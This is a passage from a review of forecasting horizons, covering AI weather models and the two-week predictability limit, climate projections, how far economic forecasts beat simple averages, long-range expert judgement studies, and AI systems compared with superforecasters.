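The result bears on the atmosphere's intrinsic limit only if the adjustments corrected errors in the starting state, but they might instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast. A correction to the starting state should help any good model, so the pair gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei. Its error fell by at most 21%, in forecasts four days ahead, while GraphCast's fell by 62% at the same lead time. Pangu-Weather improved less partly for reasons such as its use of only one snapshot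 of the atmosphere, where GraphCast starts from two taken six hours apart. But the size of the gap suggests that many of the adjustments were specific to GraphCast.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, a follow-up that November, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model instead of the starting state. For each of 36 dates, they fitted a small correction to GraphCast's internal weights. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state and 80% from adjusting both together. A close fit to ten days of weather is therefore not enough to tell whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

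They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. With this rule, the adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. This suggests that a modest part of the original improvement was a real correction to the starting state. Even the 21% is not an independent check, however, because they had also chosen the changes by comparing Pangu-Weather's forecasts with the weather that followed.

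When Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate model correction for each day, the error reduction rose to 87%. Extra freedom makes it easier to match past weather, whether or not the corrections are physically meaningful. Vonich and Hakim concluded that this cast doubt on their earlier reading of the 30-day result as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests how to reconcile the GraphCast result with the older estimates. It argues that the two-week limit applies to forecasts of the atmosphere's complete state, and that some slowly changing patterns remain predictable for longer. So far only GraphCast has shown this effect, though the paper's theorem implies that other models should too.

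### AI models without the butterfly effect

AI weather models do not reproduce the pattern of error growth that Lorenz's finite limit depends on. In a physics-based model, very small starting errors grow much faster than larger ones, so each further reduction in error extends the forecast by less. In AI models, errors grow at the same rate whatever their size. These models are still chaotic, but they follow the simple formula for T, in which each halving of the starting error adds the same amount of time.

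Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data. AI models usually learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart that leave out thunderstorms and other small, fast motions. The group argues that this missing detail is a major reason AI forecasts are so accurate, because a network can learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems without picking up the errors they generate. A physics-based model with a fine grid has to calculate many of the small motions, so it gets their errors too.

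The group tested the idea on a simplified system that Lorenz devised, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motions. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different selections of the data. The network trained on the least detailed data, which contained only the slow variables at long intervals, forecast those variables about seven times as accurately as the network trained on complete data. Only networks trained on complete or nearly complete data showed the rapid growth of tiny errors.

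In another experiment, the group trained a network to work backwards from today's weather to yesterday's. Its reconstructions stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts by a matching network that ran forward. Physical equations fail almost at once when run backwards, because processes that normally smooth out differences, such as friction, then amplify them. The network's success suggests that it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

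Huawei released Pangu-Weather in four versions, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, the time for which forecasts stayed useful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, and tiny errors began to grow in a way that resembled the butterfly effect.

A simpler possible explanation is that shorter steps give errors more chances to accumulate. A ten-day forecast takes 10 steps in the 24-hour version and 240 in the one-hour version, and each step can add error. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, found that a much simpler network did far better when it jumped straight to the target date than when it took many short steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that the one-hour version produced fluctuations at the smallest scales that barely exist in its training data, which may be a sign of accumulating artefacts. In the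 simplified system, the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because networks trained only on the slow variables generally kept their smooth behaviour even at the shortest step. For Pangu-Weather, the comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The two research groups explain the missing butterfly effect differently. Vonich and Hakim suggest in their first paper that it may reflect the real atmosphere, in which small-scale errors might have only a weak influence on large weather systems. Durran and Gingrich's storm simulations give that view some support. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, the effect is missing because of the training data, and AI models trained on such data cannot be used to find the atmosphere's limit. The second explanation has better experimental support so far, since networks of the same design gained or lost the effect when only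 the data changed. However, that experiment used a system of 264 variables, and nobody has repeated it with data that captures the atmosphere's small-scale motions.

The practical limit has moved much less than the debate might suggest. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models and three physics-based ones at lead times of 10 to 15 days. Only two of the AI models, FuXi and ArchesWeather, beat the long-run seasonal average at forecasting temperatures over the world's land. Their typical errors were 8.0% and 5.3% smaller, which makes their mean squared errors about 15% and 10% smaller. On day 15, FuXi's advantage was down to 3.0% and ArchesWeather no longer had one. Both models also produced overly smooth maps that resembled the seasonal average.

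### Why climate projections can reach further

Climate scientists project temperatures decades ahead, although nobody can forecast the weather for a day next month. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, explained this by separating two kinds of prediction. Predictions of the first kind are about how the climate will develop from its present state, for example whether the next winter will be colder than normal. Predictions of the second kind are about how the climate would differ under other conditions, and his example was a doubling of carbon dioxide. These predictions hardly depend on today's weather, so errors in measuring it do not ruin them.

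Predictions of the first kind can reach further ahead for averages than for daily weather, though they eventually fail for both. Lorenz suggested that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. Slowly changing parts of the system, such as sea temperatures, make these longer predictions possible because they influence the weather for months. ECMWF has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, and it regards them as evidence that careful forecasting can go beyond two weeks.

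When outside conditions push an average steadily in one direction, skill can even increase with lead time. Suppose the world warms by 0.2°C per decade, individual years typically differ from that trend by 0.1°C, and skill is measured against a forecast that the temperature stays at its present long-run level. A forecaster who knows the trend has a skill of only 4% one year ahead, because the expected warming is small compared with the yearly variation. The skill rises to 80% ten years ahead and 97% thirty years ahead.

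In practice the forecaster has to estimate the trend, which depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people will emit. Lorenz pointed out that calculating the effect of doubled carbon dioxide is a forecast of the first kind only if someone also predicts that the doubling will happen.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten were consistent with the observations. Fourteen were consistent after the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. Several projections were therefore wrong because of their assumptions about human activity rather than their models of the climate.

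Lorenz also described when forecasts of averages would fail. Some systems have more than one long-lasting pattern and occasionally switch between them. He noted a conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are an example. Averages from one pattern are a poor guide to another, and a model tuned to data from the first may not work in the second.

### What carries over to AI

For the weather, at least, averages are easier to forecast than details, contrary to what the sceptic expects. A limit on forecasting particular events also implies little about the limit for long-run averages of the same system. Both points are reasons to measure AI's horizons separately for each quantity, but they do not show which of its averages can be forecast.

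The two-week figure has no counterpart for AI. Meteorologists derived it from models built on the known equations of the atmosphere, and AI progress has no such equations. Nobody has measured a doubling time for errors in AI forecasts either, and T cannot be calculated without one.

AI forecasters also lack repeated trials. Lorenz had forecasts for 100 days from a single winter, and Vonich and Hakim had 732 starting times from a single year. The current period of deep learning began in 2012, and the years from then to the end of 2026 contain only three non-overlapping five-year periods, even counting the last as complete. Forecasting many AI quantities at once helps only partly, because the forecast errors may share a cause.

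The closest AI equivalent of a climate projection is a conditional forecast, such as how capable models would become if developers used ten times as much computing power. Such a forecast would rely on patterns in past results, since no established physical theory connects computing power to ability. Forecasters could still follow Hausfather and colleagues by recording their assumptions about computing power and investment separately from the relationship they expect between those inputs and progress. If a forecast then fails, they can check whether the assumptions or the expected relationship was wrong.

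## How far ahead do economic forecasts beat a simple average?

Economics is a closer comparison for AI than weather because economists have no established equations to work from, outcomes depend on human decisions, and nobody knows the economy's current state exactly. Economists also publish forecasts for several lead times, so their records show how accuracy declines further ahead. Published estimates of how far ahead growth forecasts beat a simple average range from about one quarter to six, and much of that spread comes from how the studies define growth.

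### Errors and lead times

*Time Span of Forecasts and Predictive Accuracy* (Zarnowitz, 1967) compared five sets of US forecasts from 1947 to 1963. One set, from 1955 to 1963, predicted gross national product (GNP), a measure of output close to GDP, for each of the next six quarters. Its average error in the predicted change in GNP was $5.7 billion at three months ahead, $8.8 billion at six, $14.8 billion at twelve and $16.6 billion at eighteen.

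The total error grew by a factor of 2.9 while the lead time grew sixfold. Errors for single quarters stayed between $4.3 billion and $6.6 billion with no steady rise, and the sixth quarter was about as hard to forecast as the first. The total would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 if those errors had been independent, and by a factor of six if they had all been the same, so much of the error cancelled out.

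The error per quarter in predicted growth fell from 1.22 percentage points for one-quarter forecasts to 0.60 for six-quarter forecasts. Zarnowitz suspected that part of this apparent improvement arose because economic data arrive late, so forecasters also had to estimate the present. When he counted every forecast as one quarter longer, the error per quarter fell only from 0.61 to 0.51 points.

### Content horizons

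Zarnowitz's table shows how fast errors grew, but not how far ahead the forecasts beat a baseline. Galbraith uses the term "content horizon" for how far ahead forecasts beat the long-run average.

Galbraith and Tkacz estimated content horizons from US and Canadian data for 1969 to 2004. They started with models fitted to the first half of each series and forecast the second half. They tried models that used only a series' own past, models that condensed up to 229 economic series into a few common factors, and combinations of the two. The table gives the longest horizon they found for each quantity, with a cut-off of 5% skill.

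| Quantity | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly GDP growth | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |
| Monthly growth in industrial production | 1 month | Not tested |
| Government surplus or deficit, as a share of GDP | At least 16 quarters | 7 quarters |
| Trade balance, as a share of GDP | At least 16 quarters | At least 16 quarters |
| Inflation over 12 months | At least 36 months | At least 36 months |

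The methods gave broadly similar horizons, so a more sophisticated statistical technique would probably not extend them much. The cut-off sometimes mattered more. For the US three-month interest rate after inflation, the best horizon was 4 months with a 10% cut-off and 28 months with a 5% cut-off, because forecasts stayed slightly better than a simple average for years.

Galbraith and Tkacz also surveyed about 80 published forecasting studies. Among those on US GDP, the median study forecast up to eight quarters ahead, far beyond the content horizon for quarterly growth.

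### Comparing short forecasts with long ones

Diebold and Kilian's measure uses a longer-range forecast as the baseline. For a short lead time s and a longer one k, it is

P(s, k) = 1 − E[L(e_s)] / E[L(e_k)]

Here e is the forecast error, L is the loss it causes and E is the average. The loss is often the squared error, but it can also be a penalty that is heavier for overestimates, for example. The measure is the same as the skill formula if the quantity has a fixed average, the loss is the squared error and k is very large.

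*How far ahead can we forecast?* (Isiklar and Lahiri, 2006) applied this measure to Consensus Economics' monthly average forecasts of annual GDP growth in 18 developed countries from 1989 to 2004. Each year had 24 forecasts, the first made in January of the year before. For the United States, the typical error was 1.59 percentage points 24 months before the end of the target year and 1.09 points at 12 months, so the measure is 1 − (1.09/1.59)², or 53%. It is 72% for Germany and 28% for Norway.

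In most countries the forecasts hardly improved between 24 and 18 months before the end of the year being forecast. Isiklar and Lahiri concluded that forecasts have little value beyond 18 months, which is the source of the six-quarter figure. But a forecast that is no better than an earlier one may still be better than a simple rule. The 24-month forecasts were more accurate than assuming the previous year's growth would repeat in only four countries, and the 12-month forecasts were more accurate in 16. That comparison is unfair to forecasters at long lead times, because they did not yet know the previous year's growth. Isiklar and Lahiri also tried growth from two years earlier and a ten-year average, and the forecasters usually beat both at every lead time. Measured against those two baselines, the horizon was often longer than two years.

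### How a definition can stretch a horizon

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, summarise the published horizons as barely more than one quarter for quarterly growth, about four quarters for year-on-year growth and up to six quarters for annual growth. They attribute the differences partly to how growth is defined.

Suppose nobody can predict whether growth in a future quarter will be above or below its long-run average. Year-on-year growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so it is roughly the sum of four quarterly growth rates. One quarter ahead, a forecaster already knows three of them. Annual growth compares average output in one calendar year with the average for the year before. It depends on seven quarterly rates, weighted 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the first three are from the previous year. The table shows the skill of a forecaster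 who uses the long-run average for every unknown quarter.

| Quarters until the forecast period ends | Quarterly growth | Year-on-year growth | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 75% | 98% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 89% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 68% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

With a cut-off of 5%, the horizons are zero, three and five quarters, even though the forecaster cannot see ahead. The published horizons are each one quarter longer, at one, four and six quarters. The close match is partly luck, since the studies used different baselines and periods, but it suggests that all three published horizons may reflect the same modest ability.

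The example also roughly reproduces when forecasts improve most. Its largest gain in skill for annual growth comes between 12 and 9 months before the end of the year. Isiklar and Lahiri found the largest gain at 10 to 13 months in most of the 18 countries. They explain that a shock early in the target year can affect all four quarters, while later shocks have less time to affect growth and the economy partly absorbs earlier shocks before the year begins.

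### Telling weak skill from luck

With only a few dozen forecasts, measured skill can be positive by chance. Breitung and Knüppel designed two tests to account for this. One checks whether the forecasts' squared errors are smaller than those of the average outcome. The other checks whether outcomes tend to be higher when forecasts are higher, so a forecaster who is always too optimistic by the same amount can still show skill. They apply each test at the shortest lead time first, then at longer ones until it no longer detects skill.

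The tests were applied to Consensus Economics forecasts for eight economies from 1996 to 2016, at lead times of up to six quarters. For quarterly GDP growth, the median horizon was 1.5 quarters on the first test and 2 on the second. For quarterly consumer spending, it was 0.5 quarters on the first test and 3 on the second, a gap that may reflect biased forecasts.

For year-on-year inflation, both tests gave a median horizon of three quarters. A year-on-year rate up to three quarters ahead still includes price changes known by the current quarter, so this result shows little foresight. Galbraith and Tkacz had found a horizon of at least three years for the same measure, using data that covered the high inflation of the 1970s and the lower inflation that followed. When inflation stays far from its long-run average for years, even a forecast of no change beats that average, so a long horizon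 can reflect a poor baseline rather than forecasting skill. They warned that a shift in the average could have exaggerated their inflation horizons. Inflation was much steadier between 1996 and 2016, and long-range forecasts stayed close to the average. US forecasts made in 2016 settled at about 2.3% for the longest lead times, compared with an average of 2.27% over the period.

Advance notice can also extend a horizon. Governments usually announce large changes in sales tax well ahead, and Breitung and Knüppel at first left out periods with such changes in Japan and the UK. When they included those periods, the horizon for consumer spending in both countries rose to at least six quarters.

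The tests can also miss weak skill. In one simulation, about 3% of the variation in outcomes was predictable two quarters ahead. With 100 forecasts, the tests detected this in only 33% to 40% of runs. The AI record is much shorter, so failing to find skill in it would be weak evidence that there is none.

### Missing the recessions

A forecaster can have a respectable average error and still miss every downturn. Zarnowitz studied 16 forecasts from 1955–63, each covering six quarters, for a total of 96 predicted quarterly changes. The forecasters got the direction right in 69 cases (72%), but output fell in 24 cases, and they had predicted a rise in all 24. Always predicting growth would have been right 75% of the time.

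The other four sets did somewhat better, missing 7 of 14 declines over periods of 3 to 15 months. Zarnowitz considered whether forecasters had predicted the turning points but got the dates wrong. Counting a turn predicted at any point in the forecast hardly changed the result. He found no "significant ability of forecasters to predict a turning point several months ahead".

In a set of nine forecasts from 1959 to 1963, the average error grew with lead time only in periods that included a turning point, when the economy changed direction. The average error for the first quarter was about $5 billion with or without a turning point. For the fourth quarter, it was $9.5 billion in periods with a turning point and $3.6 billion in periods without one.

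These samples are small and old, and some of the declines were brief. But forecasters made a similar mistake much later. Isiklar and Lahiri note that forecasts for 1995, a year of sudden slowdown, seriously overestimated US growth even a month before the year ended. Because expansions last much longer than recessions, the average forecast error over all periods mostly measures how well forecasters do when the trend continues.

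### Ranges for the next 25 years

A forecast can also give a range, which can be reliable even when its central value has no skill. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested this with about 150 years of data on ten economic variables, each covering 7 to 18 countries. For each of the 136 series, six models forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. The first forecasts used 48 years of data, typically from the 1870s to 1918, and the researchers then moved the forecast date forward one year at a time.

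Each model produced a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. Lunsford and West divided the variables into those that tend to return to an average and those that can drift for decades. The first group includes growth in GDP per person, productivity, prices, money and population, along with stock returns. The second includes short-term and long-term interest rates, real exchange rates and investment as a share of GDP. The table shows how often the ranges contained the outcome, using the median across the series in each group.

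| Model | Returning: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Drifting: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past average, treating years as independent | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Past average, with a range based on slow swings in the data | 64% | 58% | 49% | 35% | 22% | 12% |
| Gradual return to the average | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Slow swings, with persistence left open | 73% | 67% | 58% | 56% | 39% | 33% |
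| Random walk from the latest value | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Slow swings around a random walk | 77% | 86% | 92% | 63% | 61% | 64% |

For the returning variables, the gradual-return and open-persistence models were well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. For the drifting ones, the random walk did best. Its median at 25 years was 72%, and the middle half of the series ranged from 39% to 84%, but Lunsford and West judged it reasonably calibrated after checking the whole forecast distribution. They found no well-calibrated model for either group at 50 years. Lunsford and West (2026), a later version under the same title, reaches the same conclusions for 10 and 25 years.

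The first two models in the table always use the past average as their central forecast, so neither has any skill against that baseline. But their ranges performed differently. For the returning variables at 10 years, one model's ranges contained the outcome 50% of the time, while the other's, which were typically 39% wider, contained it 64% of the time.

The narrower ranges fail because high years tend to follow high years. Suppose a quantity typically differs from its long-run average by 2 percentage points in any one year. If the years are independent, a ten-year average typically differs from the long-run average by only 0.63 points. If each year keeps 60% of the previous year's difference, which is close to Lunsford and West's median estimate for inflation, the ten-year average typically differs by 1.14 points. A 68% range that assumes independent years would then contain the outcome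 only about 42% of the time. A forecaster can correct this by knowing how much long averages vary, without knowing whether the next decade will be above or below average.

At 25 years, the gradual-return model's central forecasts for the returning variables were also about as accurate as the past average, but its ranges contained the outcome 66% of the time.

Very wide ranges would contain nearly every outcome, so Lunsford and West also used a score that penalises both width and misses. For the returning variables, the two well-calibrated models scored about as well as the narrow ranges, because having fewer misses offset their extra width. The random walk's ranges were 6.6 times as wide as the narrow ones at 10 years and 14 times as wide at 25. Its score at 10 years was about three times as bad.

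The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and it requires knowing whether a quantity returns to an average. Lunsford and West sorted the variables using estimates from the whole period, which a forecaster in 1918 would not have had. The open-persistence model does not require that choice, but for the drifting variables its ranges contained the outcome only 56% of the time 10 years ahead and 39% of the time 25 years ahead.

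A range for average growth also implies a range for the level of output. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2% a year for 25 years, with a 68% range of 1.4% to 2.6%. Output would be 64% higher after 25 years, with a range of 42% to 90%. Output at either end of that range is within a factor of 1.16 of the central forecast, well inside a tolerance of a factor of two.

The 136 series provide less evidence for such long lead times than their number suggests. Each country's record contains at most ten separate 10-year periods, four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods, and wars and depressions affected many countries at once. The models also had at least 48 years of data before their first forecast, more than three times as long as the deep-learning era has lasted.

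## How quickly does expert judgement lose accuracy?

Economists have long statistical records to work from, but people forecasting wars, changes of government or new technologies often have none and must rely on judgement. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the common claim that Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) proved such forecasts futile more than three to five years ahead. They write that the 2005 study "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". When the book came out, only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of its 25-year ones. Tetlock's 2015 remark about accuracy declining toward chance, which Sempere quotes, encouraged the claim.

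### What the 2005 study found

Tetlock asked political experts for probabilities on questions such as whether a ruling party would keep its majority or a country's growth would speed up. Many questions had a shorter-term and a longer-term version, covering, for example, the next election or the next two. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reproduces the scores from Tetlock's book, and the table converts them into more familiar units. The non-experts were mostly specialists forecasting outside their own field.

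| Forecasters | Lead time | Typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts | Mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts | 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts | Mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Pure guessing would predict 0% of the variation, and accuracy declined only slightly toward that level. If the typical lead times were 1.5 and 4 years, a straight line through the experts' two scores would reach zero at about 13 years, and one through the non-experts' scores at about 30. Two points are far too few to justify a straight line, but they don't suggest a limit at five years.

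The study's discouraging result was that experts' accuracy was low to begin with. Specialists struggled to beat either people from other fields or simple extrapolations of past frequencies for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock and colleagues add that accuracy fell at different rates for different regions, periods and kinds of outcome.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

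To avoid waiting decades for results, Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and concluded that they reveal little.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, with no criteria for what would count as one. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, but the available sources had figures only for other years. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and without them a record of 50% correct could come from good calibration or from severe overconfidence. Usually, no baseline was available to show how hard the questions were. Few of the original projects had planned to check their forecasts, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

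Muehlhauser also commissioned a dataset of more than 400 long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018. Every forecast was scored as a prediction of when something would first happen, so some forecasts that were accurate for their target year counted as errors. In 1975 a forecaster described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The description was true of 1985, but it counted as a 13-year error because it had already been true in 1972. A 1978 forecast that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990 was close to the actual 58.5%, but it counted as wrong because the rate had reached 55% in 1985.

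These verdicts turn small errors in level into large errors in date. The dataset has the opposite problem with forecasts that had no arrival date, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Many of these are recorded with a timing error of zero. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the results, though other researchers could rescore the same forecasts with better rules.

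### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock also collected a small set of forecasts with lead times of 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. Another 34 took part in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists and 9 specialists in border disputes and secession.

Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test, which made 42 questions over the two years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession or a dispute between states. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The table gives their average Brier scores and the score for always stating the actual frequency of change.

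| Lead time | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: actual frequency | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Across all lead times, nuclear experts had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. Border experts had no advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092. With each extra year of lead time, the score rose by about 0.002 on the nuclear questions and 0.005 on the border questions, so error grew 2.5 times as fast on the border questions.

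Part of this growth has nothing to do with judgement, because outcomes are harder to score well on when they are less lopsided, and borders changed in 10% of cases within five years but 23% within 25. A forecaster who gave the actual frequency for every case would have scored 0.08 worse at 25 years than at 5 in both subjects. Measured against that baseline, skill on borders was about a third at 5 and 10 years and about an eighth at 25. The nuclear experts' skill was about two-thirds at 10 years and a half at 25. Their skill at five years is hard to judge because only one of the 42 outcomes had happened by then. As with Brier's rain forecasts, the baseline uses frequencies that were known only afterwards.

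In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measure the chance that a randomly chosen case where the change happened had received a higher probability than one where it did not. This score does not depend on how common the changes were. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. As forecasts went from 5 to 25 years ahead, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for nuclear experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for the others. For borders it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. At 25 years, even the border forecasters were still far better than chance at telling likely changes from unlikely ones.

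The nuclear experts did better partly because they gave higher probabilities to the countries that went on to test nuclear weapons. Their average 25-year forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea were between 71% and 75%, while the others gave 51% to 54%. When the experts put a nuclear probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply giving high probabilities to every country. They did slightly worse on Iran, giving it 52% against the others' 46%.

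Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders do not easily see. For example, a country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. But borders change for many different local reasons, and few specialists know every dispute from Quebec to Kashmir.

### How much weight the study can bear

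The nuclear result depends on very few events. The five positive outcomes came from three countries, with Pakistan and North Korea each counted for both 1988 and 1997. Tetlock and colleagues tested how the scores would change if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired the bomb, the experts' advantage would have grown slightly, but an arms race across the Middle East would have reduced it.

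The forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war. The experts put the chance of a war within ten years at 5%, against 13% for the others. The experts scored better because no war happened. If one had happened by 2007, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on those questions against 0.73 for the others.

Forecasters gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points and were instructed to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding had little effect on the Brier scores, but it makes it impossible to tell whether a forecaster could distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% one.

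A more basic limitation is that the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. A subject qualified only if between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues describe this as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The results disprove the claim that judgement always fails within five years, but they are weak evidence about a field that moves as fast as AI.

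Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores to project them further ahead. The curves show border forecasts becoming no better than answering 50% every time shortly after 50 years, while nuclear experts still beat that baseline at 100 years. However, answering 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events. Against a baseline of the actual frequency of change, the border forecasters' lead had shrunk to 0.02 at 25 years, so their horizon is probably much shorter by that measure.

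### Adding up risk over time

Long lead times also make it harder to keep probabilities consistent with one another. If the risk in each period is f and never changes, the risk over T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk of an event stays constant, a 20% chance over five years implies 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Among people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more, most gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than a constant risk implies. The nuclear experts came closest to the implied probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the others stayed too close to their five-year forecasts.

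This need not be a mistake, because a forecaster who is unsure how large the risk is should also give a lower probability than the formula. Suppose the 20% reflects an even chance that the true risk every five years is either 40% or zero. The probability over 25 years is then 46%, not 67%. Five years without the event would make the zero-risk case more likely, and the formula doesn't account for this.

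### When long-range questions are easier

In the study of nuclear and border forecasts, lead time and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in error on the nuclear questions. The country a question was about mattered far more. Comparing near and distant questions can therefore completely hide the decline in accuracy when the two sets differ in kind.

Suppose a forecasting website has two kinds of question. Forecasters have a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.15 on close elections a week ahead and 0.25 three months ahead. They score 0.05 on population growth one year ahead and 0.12 five years ahead. Accuracy declines with lead time on both kinds, but an analyst who pooled them would find that five-year forecasts had about half the Brier score of three-month ones.

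Something similar happens in real data. niplav also analysed about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions. When all the forecasts were pooled, those made further ahead were slightly more accurate, and questions that stayed open longer had slightly better scores. But within individual questions that had at least ten forecasts each, early forecasts were generally less accurate than later ones.

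The difference in size is clearest in a larger set of 228,872 Metaculus forecasts. Each extra month of lead time added 0.002 to the Brier score in the pooled data, but an average of 0.08, or 40 times as much, within individual questions. Lead time appears to have almost no effect on accuracy in the pooled data because the long questions in it were easier than the short ones.

The figure from individual questions, 0.08 a month, can't be extended to forecasts made years ahead, because at that rate the score would pass 1, the worst possible, in about a year. It describes only the last weeks and months of typical questions, when news is often settling the answer. The data also include only questions with a known answer, so a question about whether something will happen by 2050 can be included early if the event happens, but usually can't be included until 2050 if it doesn't.

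Even the estimated horizon changed with the larger dataset, to 638 days with one type of curve and 111 days with the other. niplav also made 40 predictions about how the results would differ from those of the smaller dataset, and scored slightly worse than someone answering 50% every time. Those predictions had almost no lead time, so a short lead time does not guarantee skill either.

Open Philanthropy reports that ordinary forecasters in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, a tournament with mostly short-range questions, were close to chance about 375 days before a question closed. On the same kind of sorting measure, the non-experts in the nuclear study scored 0.89 at 25 years, because the nuclear questions were much easier to sort.

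The study of 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts avoids most of this problem because its questions covered the same countries at each lead time. A survey on AI could do the same by having respondents forecast a single measure, such as the share of work hours that AI assists, one, three and ten years ahead.

### Do better forecasters see further ahead?

Expertise can extend a forecasting horizon by many years. The nuclear experts' 25-year forecasts had a better Brier score than the other forecasters' ten-year forecasts (0.05 against 0.06). The nuclear experts also sorted likely cases from unlikely ones better 25 years ahead than the others did five years ahead. But expertise did not extend the border specialists' horizon, so the benefit depends on whether there is something useful for experts to know.

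Good general forecasters may also stay accurate further ahead. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters were well above chance 375 days ahead, while ordinary forecasters were not. The superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125, which Muehlhauser considers compatible with a slow decline over longer periods. However, the 375-day figure includes only questions that stayed open for more than a year, and these may have been easier than the rest.

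In the nuclear and border study, averaged forecasts were also more accurate than a typical individual's at every lead time, and the gain was largest at 25 years. A more elaborate method, designed to combine information held by different people, did best at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that by then the forecasters' special knowledge had lost much of its value and that most of their disagreement was noise, which averaging removes.

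AI systems are now among the best forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the median superforecaster on its benchmark. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions used since then.

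Metaculus has compared people and AI on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems scored 12 points below the professionals, so the result depended on which systems were included.

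Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much the ForecastBench result means. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. It objects that some questions meant to test judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are ones a system can largely answer from climate data. It also asks whether the leading systems make independent forecasts or mostly combine market prices.

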